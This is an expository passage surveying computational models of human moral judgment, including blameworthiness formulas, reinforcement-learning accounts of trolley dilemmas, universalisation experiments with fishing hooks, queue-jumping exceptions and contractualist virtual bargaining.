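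Testing for intention by fixing one outcome at a time fails when an agent has several reasons to act, each sufficient on its own. Suppose Louis bombs a restaurant table because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and would have done it for either death alone. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so by this test he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave him no motive if they were all going to happen anyway, which here contains both deaths.

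The intention a model assigns to an agent can also depend on which alternatives the modeller considers. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a job at the same pay that would please his parents instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an act with doing nothing or with what society expects, but accept that people may disagree about the right comparison.

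### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat moral responsibility as a combination of causation, intention and blameworthiness. They define how blameworthy an act is for a particular outcome by comparing it with each alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome is under the act than under the alternative, or zero if the act does not make it more likely. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, and N controls how much that cost excuses the agent. The final score is the highest value across all alternatives.

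Suppose six people will die if nobody acts. Pulling a lever cannot save five of them but reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 20%. If pulling it has no downside, a bystander who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

Costs matter when Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. If the cost of that sacrifice is 9 and N is 10, Bob's blameworthiness for letting Tom die is 0.1. If N is 100, it is 0.91. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight of cost is somewhat subjective, so the formula cannot predict anyone's judgment of Bob until a modeller has measured or assumed N.

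The definition also departs from ordinary usage. It makes someone who throws the switch in the standard trolley case fully blameworthy for the one death, because that death would not otherwise have happened, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need intention as a separate component. It gives a man who deliberately poisons someone a blameworthiness of 0 if another person would certainly have made him kill the victim anyway. They find this result reasonable and argue that such certainty is unrealistic.

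An observer can use the probabilities an agent ought to have assigned instead of the agent's own, for example when a drunk driver sincerely believes that an accident is unlikely. The calculation does not require knowing what eventually happened, so a machine could perform it before acting. Working out intentions may take far more computing time, unless only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

Blame is harder to assign in groups. If every fisherman in a fleet reasonably expects the others to overfish, each can say that his own restraint would have changed nothing, and the fleet destroys the fishery with hardly anyone to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging the group as a single agent and then dividing the blame among its members, possibly using an earlier measure of responsibility by Hana Chockler and Halpern. That measure gives a voter a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k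 is the number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's choice became decisive. Each member of a 6–5 majority scores 1, while each voter in an 11–0 decision scores 1/6.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner checked their definitions against puzzles from philosophy and ran no new experiments. Halpern later co-wrote a study of human judgments, *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021), which combined an act's causal role with what the act suggests about the person.

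### Moral dynamics

All the models above need someone to supply a list of actions, outcomes and probabilities. *Moral Dynamics*, by Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, instead starts with short animations of an agent, a fireball and a patient who may come to harm. The agent can see the fireball and touch it safely, while the patient cannot see it and burns on contact. A physics simulation generates the movements, so the researchers know how much force the agent uses at every moment.

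Like the 2015 model, moral dynamics assumes that agents weigh rewards against costs:

utility = reward − cost of the action

This model infers how much the agent wanted the harm from how much effort the agent spent on it, rather than using the removal test. A rational agent who spends 8 units of effort to push someone into a fireball must expect a reward of at least 8. The model therefore makes condemnation proportional to the total effort spent on causing the harm, and ignores any movement beforehand. One weakness is that effort gives only a minimum for how much the agent wanted the harm. Someone whose victim is already beside the fireball may want the harm just as much but need only a nudge to cause it.

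*Moral Kinematics* (Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin, 2012) proposes the main rival theory, that people base moral judgments directly on visible features such as distance, speed and contact. The theories can predict different judgments of an agent who coasts a long way downhill into a victim, because the agent travels far with little effort.

In 2021, Sosa and colleagues published a version that adds a second variable, the causal role of the agent's action in the harm, and reported three experiments. In the first, 46 people compared 11 pairs of clips and said which agent was worse. They chose the one who exerted more effort 79% of the time, and for 10 of the 11 pairs, most participants chose that agent.

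In the second experiment, which used 17 clips, effort and causal role together correlated with average moral judgments at 0.91, while the rival model, a weighted sum of visible features, reached 0.97. On held-out answers, the two models performed too similarly to tell which was better. Even a single feature, whether the agent moved at all, correlated with the judgments at 0.92.

The third experiment used 20 clips, and 209 participants remained after an attention check. Different groups rated effort, causation, responsibility and badness. The table shows how well each combination of variables matched the average ratings.

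| Variables | Responsibility | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Causal role | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Effort and causal role | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Visible features | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Causal role matters for responsibility, but it doesn't help predict badness once effort is taken into account. This supports Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's view that responsibility depends partly on causation.

The visible features fit participants' average answers as well as the psychological variables did, but were clearly worse at predicting individual participants' held-out answers. That comparison was slightly uneven because the effort models let each participant weigh effort differently, while the feature model used the same weights for everyone.

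The effort and causation figures in the table also come from other participants' ratings, not from the physics simulation. The simulation's measure of effort correlated with badness at only 0.72. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people condemn an agent more the harder they think it tried to cause harm, but the model does not yet estimate that effort from a scene the way people do.

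## Learned values for actions and outcomes

Mikhail's rules and the intention models identify features of an act that people object to, such as harm used as a means, but they do not explain how people came to object to them. People may learn these objections from experience. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman developed this idea using reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards and punishments. He replaced the dual-process hypothesis's vague contrast between emotion and reason with a distinction between two kinds of learning algorithm.

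### From emotion and reason to actions and outcomes

Cushman argued that both of the processes behind moral judgment need feeling as well as information. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge must care whether the five people live, because knowing that five is more than one does not motivate anyone by itself. Recoiling from the push but not from the switch requires processing enough information to tell the two actions apart.

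He suggested that one of the two processes attaches value to actions, such as hitting someone, and the other to outcomes, such as a broken nose. The second process favours the action likely to lead to the best outcomes.

In one of his experiments, participants performed pretend acts of violence, such as shooting an experimenter with a fake gun or smacking a doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same things. They knew nobody would get hurt, so they seem to have been averse to the action itself.

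### Two algorithms for the trolley cases

The first algorithm is called model-free because it uses no model of what causes what. It stores one number, Q, for each action in a given situation, and updates it after each experience:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward or punishment that followed the action, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The prediction error, r − Q, is the difference between the actual result and the stored value. Suppose α is 0.2 and a child has no view about pushing people, so Q is 0.

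| What follows the push | r | Prediction error | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classmate cries and a teacher scolds the child | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| The same again | −10 | −8 | −3.6 |
| The classmate laughs it off | 0 | 3.6 | −2.88 |

After three pushes, the algorithm has stored only the number −2.88 and has no record of the tears or the teachers. This explains a well-known experiment with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, they still press it after eating until they lose interest in food, because pressing has acquired a value of its own.

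On the footbridge, pushing similarly keeps its negative value even though it saves five people in the story. Throwing a switch has no such history, so its value stays near zero. Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, but Cushman cites evidence that people also learn these values by watching others or being told what happens.

The second algorithm, which is model-based, uses a causal model of the situation to predict the outcomes of each action and calculates the action's expected utility, as the models of intention do for plans. If each death counts as −1, doing nothing is worth −5 and throwing the switch is worth −1. Pushing the man is also worth −1 if his body is certain to stop the trolley. If there is a 10% chance that it will not, and all six people will die, the push is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−6) = −1.5, which is still better than −5. The model-based algorithm therefore favours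 acting in both cases and conflicts with the first algorithm only over the push.

Cushman explains the means/side-effect distinction by treating the choice of a goal as a kind of action. Someone who often makes coffee can learn to choose "get milk" as the next goal without working out why each time. In the same way, people may learn that things tend to go badly when they adopt the goal of harming someone. Pushing a person in front of a train requires that goal, while flipping a switch requires only the goal of diverting the train. Cushman also suggests that model-free learning attaches values mainly to actions rather than to doing nothing, which would help explain why people usually judge killing more harshly than letting someone die.

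*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) makes a similar proposal but adds a third system, which responds reflexively to rewards and punishments. Cushman thinks that some moral aversions, such as the aversion to incest between siblings, are partly innate rather than entirely learned.

Although the algorithms are precise, Cushman's account of the trolley cases is largely verbal. He does not specify how bad people's past experiences of pushing were, or how the two values combine into a judgment, so the account makes only directional predictions.

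### Ayars's objections

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, raises three objections. The first is that people can be strongly averse to an action without thinking it wrong. Suppose Sam goes to his favourite café every morning until an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. Model-free learning would sharply lower the value of going to cafés, and Sam might never enter one again, but he would not think that other people were wrong to go. Similarly, the participants who fired a fake gun presumably did not think it was immoral.

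Ayars concludes that an aversion needs something more to become a moral judgment, and suggests that the person must recognize that the act breaks a moral rule. On this hybrid view, people condemn the push both because it breaks a rule against intentional harm and because they are averse to pushing. The drawback is that the theory now needs rules, when much of its appeal was that it seemed to explain moral judgment using only general learning processes and an understanding of harm.

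Cushman's original article contains a partial answer. Applying a rule is a mental action, so it too could acquire value if it has led to good results in the past. This might explain why people apply a rule in a particular situation, but it doesn't explain where the rule came from, or why people regard breaking it as wrong rather than just unpleasant.

The second objection is that if aversion to the push comes from experience, people with different experiences should judge it differently. Ayars notes that exposure to violence varies widely, yet about 90% of people condemn the push, as do children as young as three. Boys use physical aggression more than girls and watch more violent television, so on Ayars's reading of the theory, men should condemn the push more than women do. But a study of 8,778 people found men slightly more willing to accept the sacrifice in cases like the footbridge.

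Ayars considers the reply that a little experience may be enough, and the learning rule supports it. If every push leads to a punishment of −10 and α is 0.2, Q reaches −8.9 after ten pushes and can never fall below −10. A child who has seen ten pushes end badly would therefore be almost as averse as one who has seen a thousand. How pushes usually turn out matters more than how many someone has seen. Someone who often watches film heroes win fights might learn a milder aversion, which would fit the finding about men. But unless researchers measure these experiences, the theory can accommodate a difference in either direction.

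The later 42-country study found that answers about the push also vary more than Ayars assumed, but it did not establish whether experience of violence explains the variation.

Cushman's theory does make a more specific prediction, that people will condemn typical ways of causing harm more than unusual ones. In his example, pushing someone with one's hands should seem worse than pushing them with one's buttocks. Ayars replies that pushing with the buttocks is funny, which could affect the answers. An experiment by Greene and colleagues, in which the bystander pushes the man with a long pole, may be a better test. Using a pole is unusual, but participants condemned it as much as pushing him by hand.

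The third objection is to Cushman's explanation of the means/side-effect distinction. He compares the goal of harming someone with the goal of diverting a train, but the bystander who diverts the train also knows it will kill a man. Cushman therefore has to explain why people learn a stronger aversion to harm they intend than to harm they merely foresee.

One possible explanation is that the relevant kind of learning ignores foreseen side effects. Cushman and Adam Morris have shown that people can learn values for choices that lead to the same goal, such as reaching a blue screen. But participants both intended and foresaw that result, so the experiment cannot show whether intending it or foreseeing it mattered. Ayars proposes comparing outcomes that are goals with those that people only foresee.

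The other possible explanation is that intended harm has usually led to worse consequences for the person who caused it. Ayars doubts this because adults rarely excuse a child for foreseen harm. A child who grabs a toy from a shelf, knowing that the other toys will fall and break, still gets into trouble. The conditions under which double effect excuses a side effect are rare in ordinary life, so children have few chances to learn the distinction between intended and foreseen harm.

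In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) offers an alternative that also relies on general learning processes. He suggests that people build causal and evaluative models of the social world, partly by simulating other people's experiences, and that moral intuitions draw on these models. He cites evidence that when rats rest after exploring a maze, their brain activity traces shortcuts they have never taken. If people also use such models quickly and without effort, a fast intuition need not come from a stored value for an action. Railton's approach does not require people to have had bad experiences with pushing, but it must explain in some other way why so many people reject a push that would save more lives.

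### The moral two-step task

Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of learning by observing what people choose after an unlikely event leads to a good or bad result. Psychologists had already used tasks based on this method to study harm to others. Participants chose between options such as abstract symbols, and the result determined whether another person received an electric shock or heard a loud noise. These choices did not resemble moral dilemmas, so *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that did.

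Participants imagined working for a railway company and having to send a runaway wagon, loaded with explosives and dangerous pathogens, left or right at a junction. The left track leads to a reservoir, where an explosion would infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of those infected. The right track is closed because a colleague is working there, and the wagon may kill him. Tahmasebi and colleagues classed the reservoir as the choice that follows moral rules, because it obeys the closure sign and avoids killing the colleague. They classed the closed track as the choice favoured by cost-benefit reasoning, because one death is fewer than the two expected from an outbreak. Most people in a pilot study classified the choices the same way.

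Each participant made this decision 125 times. A computer carried out the order 70% of the time, but in the other 30% an error sent the wagon down the track the participant had not chosen. Either track could then lead to a good outcome, in which nobody was harmed, or a bad one. The chances of a good outcome on each track drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had a reason to keep learning.

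Suppose a participant chooses the colleague's track, but an error sends the wagon to the reservoir, which stays intact. Model-free learning credits the choice that preceded the good result, so the participant becomes more likely to choose the colleague's track again. Model-based learning raises the value of the reservoir, so the participant becomes more likely to choose the reservoir next time, because that is the best way to get the wagon there. The two algorithms therefore make opposite predictions after an error.

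| Last trial | Model-free prediction | Model-based prediction | Observed repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order carried out, good outcome | Repeat more | Repeat more | 90.2% |
| Order carried out, bad outcome | Repeat less | Repeat less | 87.0% |
| Error, good outcome | Repeat more | Repeat less | 88.6% |
| Error, bad outcome | Repeat less | Repeat more | 88.7% |

Overall, the 130 participants in the analysis repeated a choice slightly more often after a good outcome than after a bad one, as model-free learning predicts. But this difference appeared only when the computer had carried out the order, which indicates model-based learning. Tahmasebi and colleagues concluded that people use both, and that the two influences roughly cancel out after an error.

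They also fitted a model that combines the two algorithms. Its model-free part uses the update rule above, with +1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one. Its model-based part learns a value V for each track and then allows for computer errors:

model-based value of choosing the colleague's track = 0.7 × V(colleague's track) + 0.3 × V(reservoir)

In the example above, suppose all values start at 0 and α is 0.5. The model-free value of choosing the colleague's track rises to 0.5. V(reservoir) also rises to 0.5, which gives model-based values of 0.35 for choosing the reservoir and 0.15 for choosing the colleague's track. The final value of each choice is a weighted average of its model-based and model-free values, and a logistic function converts the difference between the two final values into a choice probability.

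The average weight on the model-based value was 45%. A quarter of participants had a weight below 25%, and a tenth had one above 75%. The fitting procedure initially treated all weights as equally likely, so estimates may have ended up near the middle for participants whose choices provided little information about their weights. However, Tahmasebi and colleagues checked that the procedure could recover known weights from simulated data.

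The effects in this experiment are small. Participants repeated their previous choice almost 90% of the time, and outcomes changed this rate by about three percentage points at most. Participants would also respond to good and bad results after the computer obeyed, but not after it made an error, if they dismissed errors as irrelevant and learned nothing from them. The fitted model did not include this possibility.

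Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with their study. They wanted to know how people learn which moral strategy to use, such as following rules or weighing good and bad outcomes. But every trial used the same dilemma, so participants may have learned only which track to choose or which key to press.

In a related study, *Learning From Outcomes Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) ran four experiments with a total of 2,328 people. Participants faced 13 varied, realistic dilemmas, each offering one choice that followed a moral rule and another favoured by cost-benefit reasoning. They saw the consequences of each decision before moving on, and adapted to them over the 13 choices. According to Tahmasebi and colleagues, the learning also carried over to a real decision about donating money. The study is better evidence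 that people learn strategies, though its design could not separate the two algorithms well.

Cushman linked model-free learning to refusing the push and model-based learning to accepting it. In the newer experiments, however, either kind of learning can make a person more likely to follow rules or to weigh consequences, depending on which approach has worked out better. These experiments do not test Cushman's claim that past experience makes people averse to pushing.

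### Emotion or motivation: two models in CLARION

Cushman kept two processes and redefined them. Bretz and Sun (2018), in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, instead compared two theories, one based on conflict between emotion and reason and the other on human motivation. They built a computational model of each and tested the models' simulations against human data.

Their work draws on CLARION, a cognitive architecture that Ron Sun has developed over three decades. Sun describes it as combining implicit processes, which operate without conscious reasoning, with explicit ones. It learns mainly by reinforcement but can also form explicit rules. A person might similarly become uneasy about lying after several bad experiences and only later adopt the rule "don't lie". CLARION also represents motivation, which Sun treats as the basis for emotion, personality and morality.

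The emotion-reason conflict theory is a version of the dual-process hypothesis. A motivational theory starts instead from what people want and need. The footbridge case could engage several motives, such as concern for the victims, a wish for others' approval and respect for shared rules. These motives could influence both an immediate feeling and a deliberate argument, so the main conflict need not be between emotion and reason.

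In his work on these two views, Sun has considered three findings from trolley experiments. Two are the effects of personal force and intention. The third is that cognitive load, a second mental task given to people while they judge, slows down those who accept the sacrifice in cases like the footbridge. Supporters of the conflict theory take this as evidence that acceptance depends on effortful reasoning.

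Bretz and Sun report that the motivational model reproduces the data originally used to support the conflict theory, as well as a wider range of findings. They conclude that the motivational model is more accurate.

If the motivational model can reproduce the original data, those data do not uniquely support a conflict between emotion and reason. Comparing the models may also reveal findings that one of them cannot reproduce.

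However, the comparison cannot rule out the conflict theory, because another version of it might give different results, as the three formulas for the means/side-effect hypothesis did. Supporters of the conflict theory might have built a better model of it than researchers developing its rival did. A theory with several motives may also fit more findings simply because it gives the modeller more to adjust.

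A more decisive test would use a new case for which the models make different predictions. For example, researchers could tell some participants that everyone will learn what the bystander did and others that nobody will, while keeping the push and the number of lives the same. A motivational model that included a wish for approval could predict in advance that the two groups would judge differently. The basic conflict theory gives no reason to expect a difference. Its supporters could argue that publicity changes the emotional response, but they would need to add that to their model before seeing the results.

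## Judging by what everyone could do or would agree to

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, but the models described so far have trouble explaining why. Not voting is legal and breaks none of the fixed rules in Mikhail's moral grammar. One missing vote almost never changes a result, so it rarely harms anyone. Few people have suffered for not voting, so most have had little chance to learn an aversion to it. When asked what is wrong with it, people often answer, "What if everybody did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turned this reasoning into a computational model.

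### A formula for "What if everybody did that?"

If people judged an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it, becoming a dentist would seem wrong, since society would collapse if everyone became one. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that people imagine everyone feeling free to do the act. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, but few people want to, so no harm follows. One input to the model is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, whom Levine and colleagues call the interested parties.

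This kind of reasoning, called universalisation, is most distinctive in threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. The model compares a world in which nobody does the act with one in which all the interested parties do:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of interested parties and U(n) is the total benefit or harm if n people act. The parameter τ controls how strongly consequences affect the judgment, and β sets a general leaning towards approval (if negative) or disapproval (if positive).

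Suppose 20 people fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook goes on sale. If seven or fewer people use it, each user gains 1 unit and nobody loses anything. If eight or more use it, the fish die out and each of the 20 people ends up 2 units worse off, a total of −40. John wants to use the hook. If three people including John are interested, U(3) is 3. With τ at 0.05 and β at −1, the exponent is 0.05 × (0 − 3) − 1 = −1.15, and the predicted acceptability is 0.76. If ten people are interested, U(10) is −40, the exponent is 1, and the predicted acceptability falls to 0.27. The model makes this prediction even if John knows that the other nine will never use the hook.

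An ordinary outcome model compares what will happen if John uses the hook with what will happen if he does not. A pessimistic version makes the same comparison but assumes that all the other interested parties will use the hook. With the same invented numbers, the three models give different predictions.

| Model | 3 interested | 8 interested | 10 interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalisation | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
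| Ordinary outcome model | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pessimistic outcome model | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The pessimistic model predicts that people will object only when John's hook would be the eighth. With fewer hooks the fish survive, and with more they die whatever John does. Levine and colleagues also considered a rule model, in which judgment depends only on whether a rule forbids the act, and a norm model, in which people condemn an act if enough others seem to think it wrong.

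### The fishing experiments

In the main experiment, about 600 participants judged stories like this one. John asks each of the other holidaymakers at a lake about the new hook. In one version, none of them wants to use it. In the other, they all want to use it but have decided not to, to protect the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his using it will do no harm. When nobody else was interested, 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook, compared with 44% when everyone was interested. The outcome and rule models predict no difference between the two versions.

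The norm model could explain the result, because participants who read that 19 people want the hook but refrain might infer that using it is wrong. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 250 people, in which the others always refused the hook out of a personal commitment to traditional fishing. When widespread use would destroy the fish, 51% of participants allowed John to use the hook. When even widespread use would do no damage, 93% did. The others' refusal was the same in both versions, so a norm cannot explain the difference.

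A third experiment tested whose interests count. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant condemn acts that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them. To see whether people judge this way, Levine and colleagues had John run a tour boat and replaced the hook with a motor oil that would raise everyone's profits. If too many people used the oil, the fish would die, which would hurt the fishermen but not John. Approval still fell from 71% when nobody else was interested in using the oil to 42% when everyone was, so participants apparently counted the fishermen's losses as well as John's.

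Levine and colleagues tested the formula by asking 350 people to judge John's act with six numbers of interested parties. Of these people, 55% always approved, 18% always disapproved, and 27% changed their answers depending on the number. Approval in this last group fell most sharply around the threshold, whether the story set it at a low or a high number of hooks. The researchers fitted τ and β only to this group's answers, using the same values for both thresholds. The fit improved when they replaced their assumed values of U with ratings from a separate group of participants, which suggests that people universalise using their own view of the consequences.

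These results are good evidence that some people universalise, but the formula describes only about a quarter of this sample. The sample was also selective, because it excluded the half of the 700 people recruited who failed control questions about the story.

Kohlberg thought people usually learn to universalise only as adults, after studying philosophy. Levine and colleagues told children aged four to eleven about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to say this was okay if no other child wanted a stone. But the effect was small. Of 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed in the predicted direction and 11 changed in the opposite direction.

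The modeller must also choose which principle to universalise. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle might be "anyone may use the hook" or "anyone named John may use the hook on 17 July". The second would do no harm if everyone followed it. People presumably see that it is the wrong principle, but the model does not explain how.

### When people allow queue-jumping

People can use universalisation to find a rule where none exists, but they also have to decide when to break an existing rule. Read literally, a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out ambulances and wheelchairs. Because rigid constraints on AI systems can go wrong in the same way, Awad, Levine and colleagues studied exceptions to the rule against jumping a queue in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (2024; first version released in 2022).

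The 301 participants imagined a queue at a deli, an airport security check or a single bathroom. They read about people with different reasons for going to the front, 25 in all, and said yes or no when asked if each was acceptable. They also rated how the queue-jumping would affect the queue as a whole, the first, middle and last people in it, and the queue-jumper. Finally, they were asked how likely the situation was and how things would go if everyone in that situation jumped the queue.

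No simple rule explained the answers. One candidate rule was that people may skip the queue if they do not want its main service, which at the deli is buying food. This fits the answers about a customer who had dropped his spoon and needed another, since about 85% of participants allowed him to go ahead. But about 89% also allowed a diabetic who urgently needed to buy something sugary, and only about 31% allowed a customer who just wanted to ask about a catering order.

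The rating about everyone jumping the queue correlated more strongly with the verdicts than any other rating. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people universalise when deciding whether to make an exception. The correlation is weaker evidence than the fishing experiments, because someone who already thinks an act is wrong may therefore expect bad results if everyone does it.

The rated benefit to the queue-jumper had no clear effect on the verdicts. This is surprising, since about 59% of participants let someone jump the airport queue when that person's flight left in 20 minutes, but only about 19% did when it left in three hours. The question about benefit may not have measured how urgently the person needed to go first.

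To represent these judgments, Awad and colleagues modified the conditional preference network, or CP-net. A CP-net is a diagram of preferences that depend on one another, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. It has no separate place for facts about the situation or for estimates of consequences, so they added both. The result, called a SEP-net, has three layers:

- **Scenario variables** record the location and the reason for jumping the queue.
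- **Evaluation variables** hold the ratings of the consequences.
- **The preference variable** is the verdict.

A direct link from the location to the verdict represents a fast judgment by rule. A path through the ratings represents slower thinking about outcomes or about what everyone could do.

The simplest version predicts a person's verdict by majority vote. It takes one vote from each of the six questions about consequences other than the one about the queue-jumper's benefit. For each of these questions, it divides the possible ratings into four ranges, finds the range that contains this person's rating, and uses the verdict that most other people with ratings in that range gave on the same case.

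On answers held back from training, this version was right 78.7% of the time. XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, did equally well, although Awad and colleagues describe their model as outperforming its competitors. A set of 100 neural networks reached 71.7%. Going by the published approval rates, always guessing the more common answer to each case would be right about 72% of the time, about seven percentage points below the SEP-net.

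A more serious limitation is that the model uses a separate table for each reason. It would have no table for a twenty-sixth reason, such as a customer smelling gas, although people could judge that case immediately.

### What the parties would agree to

When an act affects only a few people, one can judge it by asking what they would agree to. Contractualism, a family of moral theories, bases right and wrong on such agreements. In the corresponding mental process, called virtual bargaining, people judge an act by the deal that those affected would reach if they could negotiate.

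*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews the experiments on virtual bargaining, including Le Pargneux's own. In one set, by Levine and colleagues, a stranger offers someone a sum such as $1 million to paint a neighbour's house blue without the neighbour's permission. Many participants thought it acceptable to take the money, but their answers depended on whether the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour. If the neighbour would put up with a blue house for $20,000, both people could be better off with an offer of $1 million but not with one of $1,000.

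Participants were also more willing to allow the painting when the story described the neighbour as reasonable and likely to agree. They thought it better to compensate the neighbour than to give the money to charity, which is hard to explain if people care only about total benefit. According to Le Pargneux, a model of virtual bargaining explained important features of the answers that models based only on rules or only on outcomes could not.

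To make predictions, a model needs a definition of what people would agree to. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose two colleagues can earn $100 together and nothing apart. If one receives x dollars, the product is x × (100 − x), which is highest when x is 50. If that colleague could earn $40 alone, the product becomes (x − 40) × (100 − x), which is highest when x is 70.

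The Nash solution therefore favours people who have less to lose if talks fail. Le Pargneux and Cushman found a similar tendency in moral judgment. They wrote 12 stories in which two people would both benefit if either did something unpleasant, such as travelling to a client's office. In five experiments, participants judged what each person could appropriately ask or refuse, and their judgments favoured the person with more bargaining power. A model that universalises by adding up everyone's benefits would not predict this, because the total is the same whichever of two similar people makes the trip. The finding describes how people judge, and a designer might well not want a machine to favour whoever is in the stronger position.

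None of this shows that people imagine a series of offers and counter-offers. Le Pargneux thinks they usually go straight to a likely result, such as an even split, often without conscious thought. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a more explicit process for social robots and chatbots, which would model virtual bargaining as an exchange of competing reasons. The proposal follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

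### Rules as cheap substitutes for agreement

Nobody can negotiate every decision, even in imagination. Levine, Nick Chater and others combined this observation with contractualism in a theory called resource-rational contractualism. It holds that the ideal moral judgment is the one everyone affected would agree to after real negotiation, and that people use shortcuts to approximate it with limited time and effort.

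Le Pargneux explains that some shortcuts, including virtual bargaining, universalisation and weighing costs against benefits, require a model of the situation. Others, such as following a rule or a precedent, require hardly any thought but are less accurate.

This fits the earlier models into a single theory. A rule against unwanted physical contact, like the one in Mikhail's moral grammar, works as a standing agreement that saves people from negotiating each time. Universalisation is a way to find a rule that a large group could accept when separate bargains would be impractical. In the fishing example, John only has to ask what would happen if everyone who wanted the hook felt free to use it, rather than imagine a negotiation with 19 people.

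The theory makes two predictions that its parts do not. First, people will revise or suspend a rule when a new agreement would benefit everyone. A rule model with a fixed list of exceptions does not explain where new exceptions come from. Second, people will put more effort into a judgment when more is at stake. The universalisation formula has no term for effort, so it does not predict when people will use the formula.

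### Breadth and depth

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, formalise a similar trade-off between accuracy and effort. Their ideal is the course of action that produces the greatest total welfare over time, though they leave open what welfare consists of. Agreement has no special role in this ideal. They argue that a limited agent has to simplify the problem by representing fewer things and looking less far ahead.

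They draw a moral situation as a network. The nodes are the people or things that matter, and the links show which of them affect which. The breadth of a representation is the number of nodes plus the number of links. In the fishing example, 20 people and a lake make 21 nodes. Each person affects the lake and the lake affects each person, which makes 40 links and a breadth of 61. An agent that treats the 20 people as one group needs only two nodes and two links, for a breadth of 4.

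The drawback of the simpler picture is that the agent must treat every member of the group the same way. It can allow everyone to use the hook or nobody, but it cannot make an exception for John. Someone who universalises reasons in much the same way, so the framework offers a possible explanation of why universalisation might save effort, although Kanwal and colleagues do not present their definitions as a model of it.

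Depth is the number of steps into the future that the agent considers. With depth H, it estimates the value of an action as:

value = U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + … + γ^H U_H

Each U is the welfare at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Suppose the new hook increases welfare by 1 unit in each of the first three seasons but reduces welfare by 10 units in the fourth, when the fish run out. If γ is 0.9, an agent with a depth of 2 considers only the first three seasons and values the hook at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so it approves. An agent with a depth of 3 also considers the fourth season, which lowers the value by 7.29 to −4.58, so it disapproves.

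Kanwal and colleagues call the expected loss from using such an approximation "moral regret". They conclude that people with the same values can disagree because one considers more parties while another looks further ahead. Their paper is theoretical, and finding out how much moral disagreement arises this way would take an experiment.

### Which mechanism, and when?

A theory that includes rules, outcomes, universalisation and bargaining may be able to explain any answer after the fact. In the fishing study, for example, a theorist could attribute constant approval to an outcome calculation, constant disapproval to a rule and changing answers to universalisation. Like a model with too many free parameters, the theory risks overfitting. The risk is smaller if it specifies when people use each mechanism. Levine and colleagues leave this open in their paper on universalisation. They note that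 anyone who universalises only some of the time faces a "strategy selection problem" of knowing which strategy to use in a given case.

One reply is that each mechanism predicts a different pattern of judgments, and none predicts that people will object to the hook when nobody else wants it but approve when everyone does. Researchers can also check an explanation against separate data. Among participants who rated the consequences of the hook, 14.6% thought that even one user would make things worse. An outcome calculation could therefore lead a similar share of people to disapprove every time, and 18% of a different group did. Because the groups were different, these figures do not show that the same people held both views.

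The type of case also helps predict which type of reasoning people use. When Levine and colleagues asked 130 people why various acts were wrong, "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" was a convincing reason in 77% of responses about threshold problems. The figure was 29% for unfair acts and 33% for failures to help as many people as possible, but 52% for harmful acts such as hitting someone, so the type of case predicts the type of reasoning only roughly.

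A more general answer, from resource-rational contractualism, is that people use a more demanding method when the gain in accuracy is worth the effort. Suppose the rule against altering other people's property gives the wrong answer in one case out of ten, and imagining a negotiation takes 5 units of effort. Imagining the negotiation is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer is worse than spending 50 units of effort, because a tenth of 50 is 5. A theory that specified these numbers in advance would predict exactly when people should switch from the rule to imagined negotiation.

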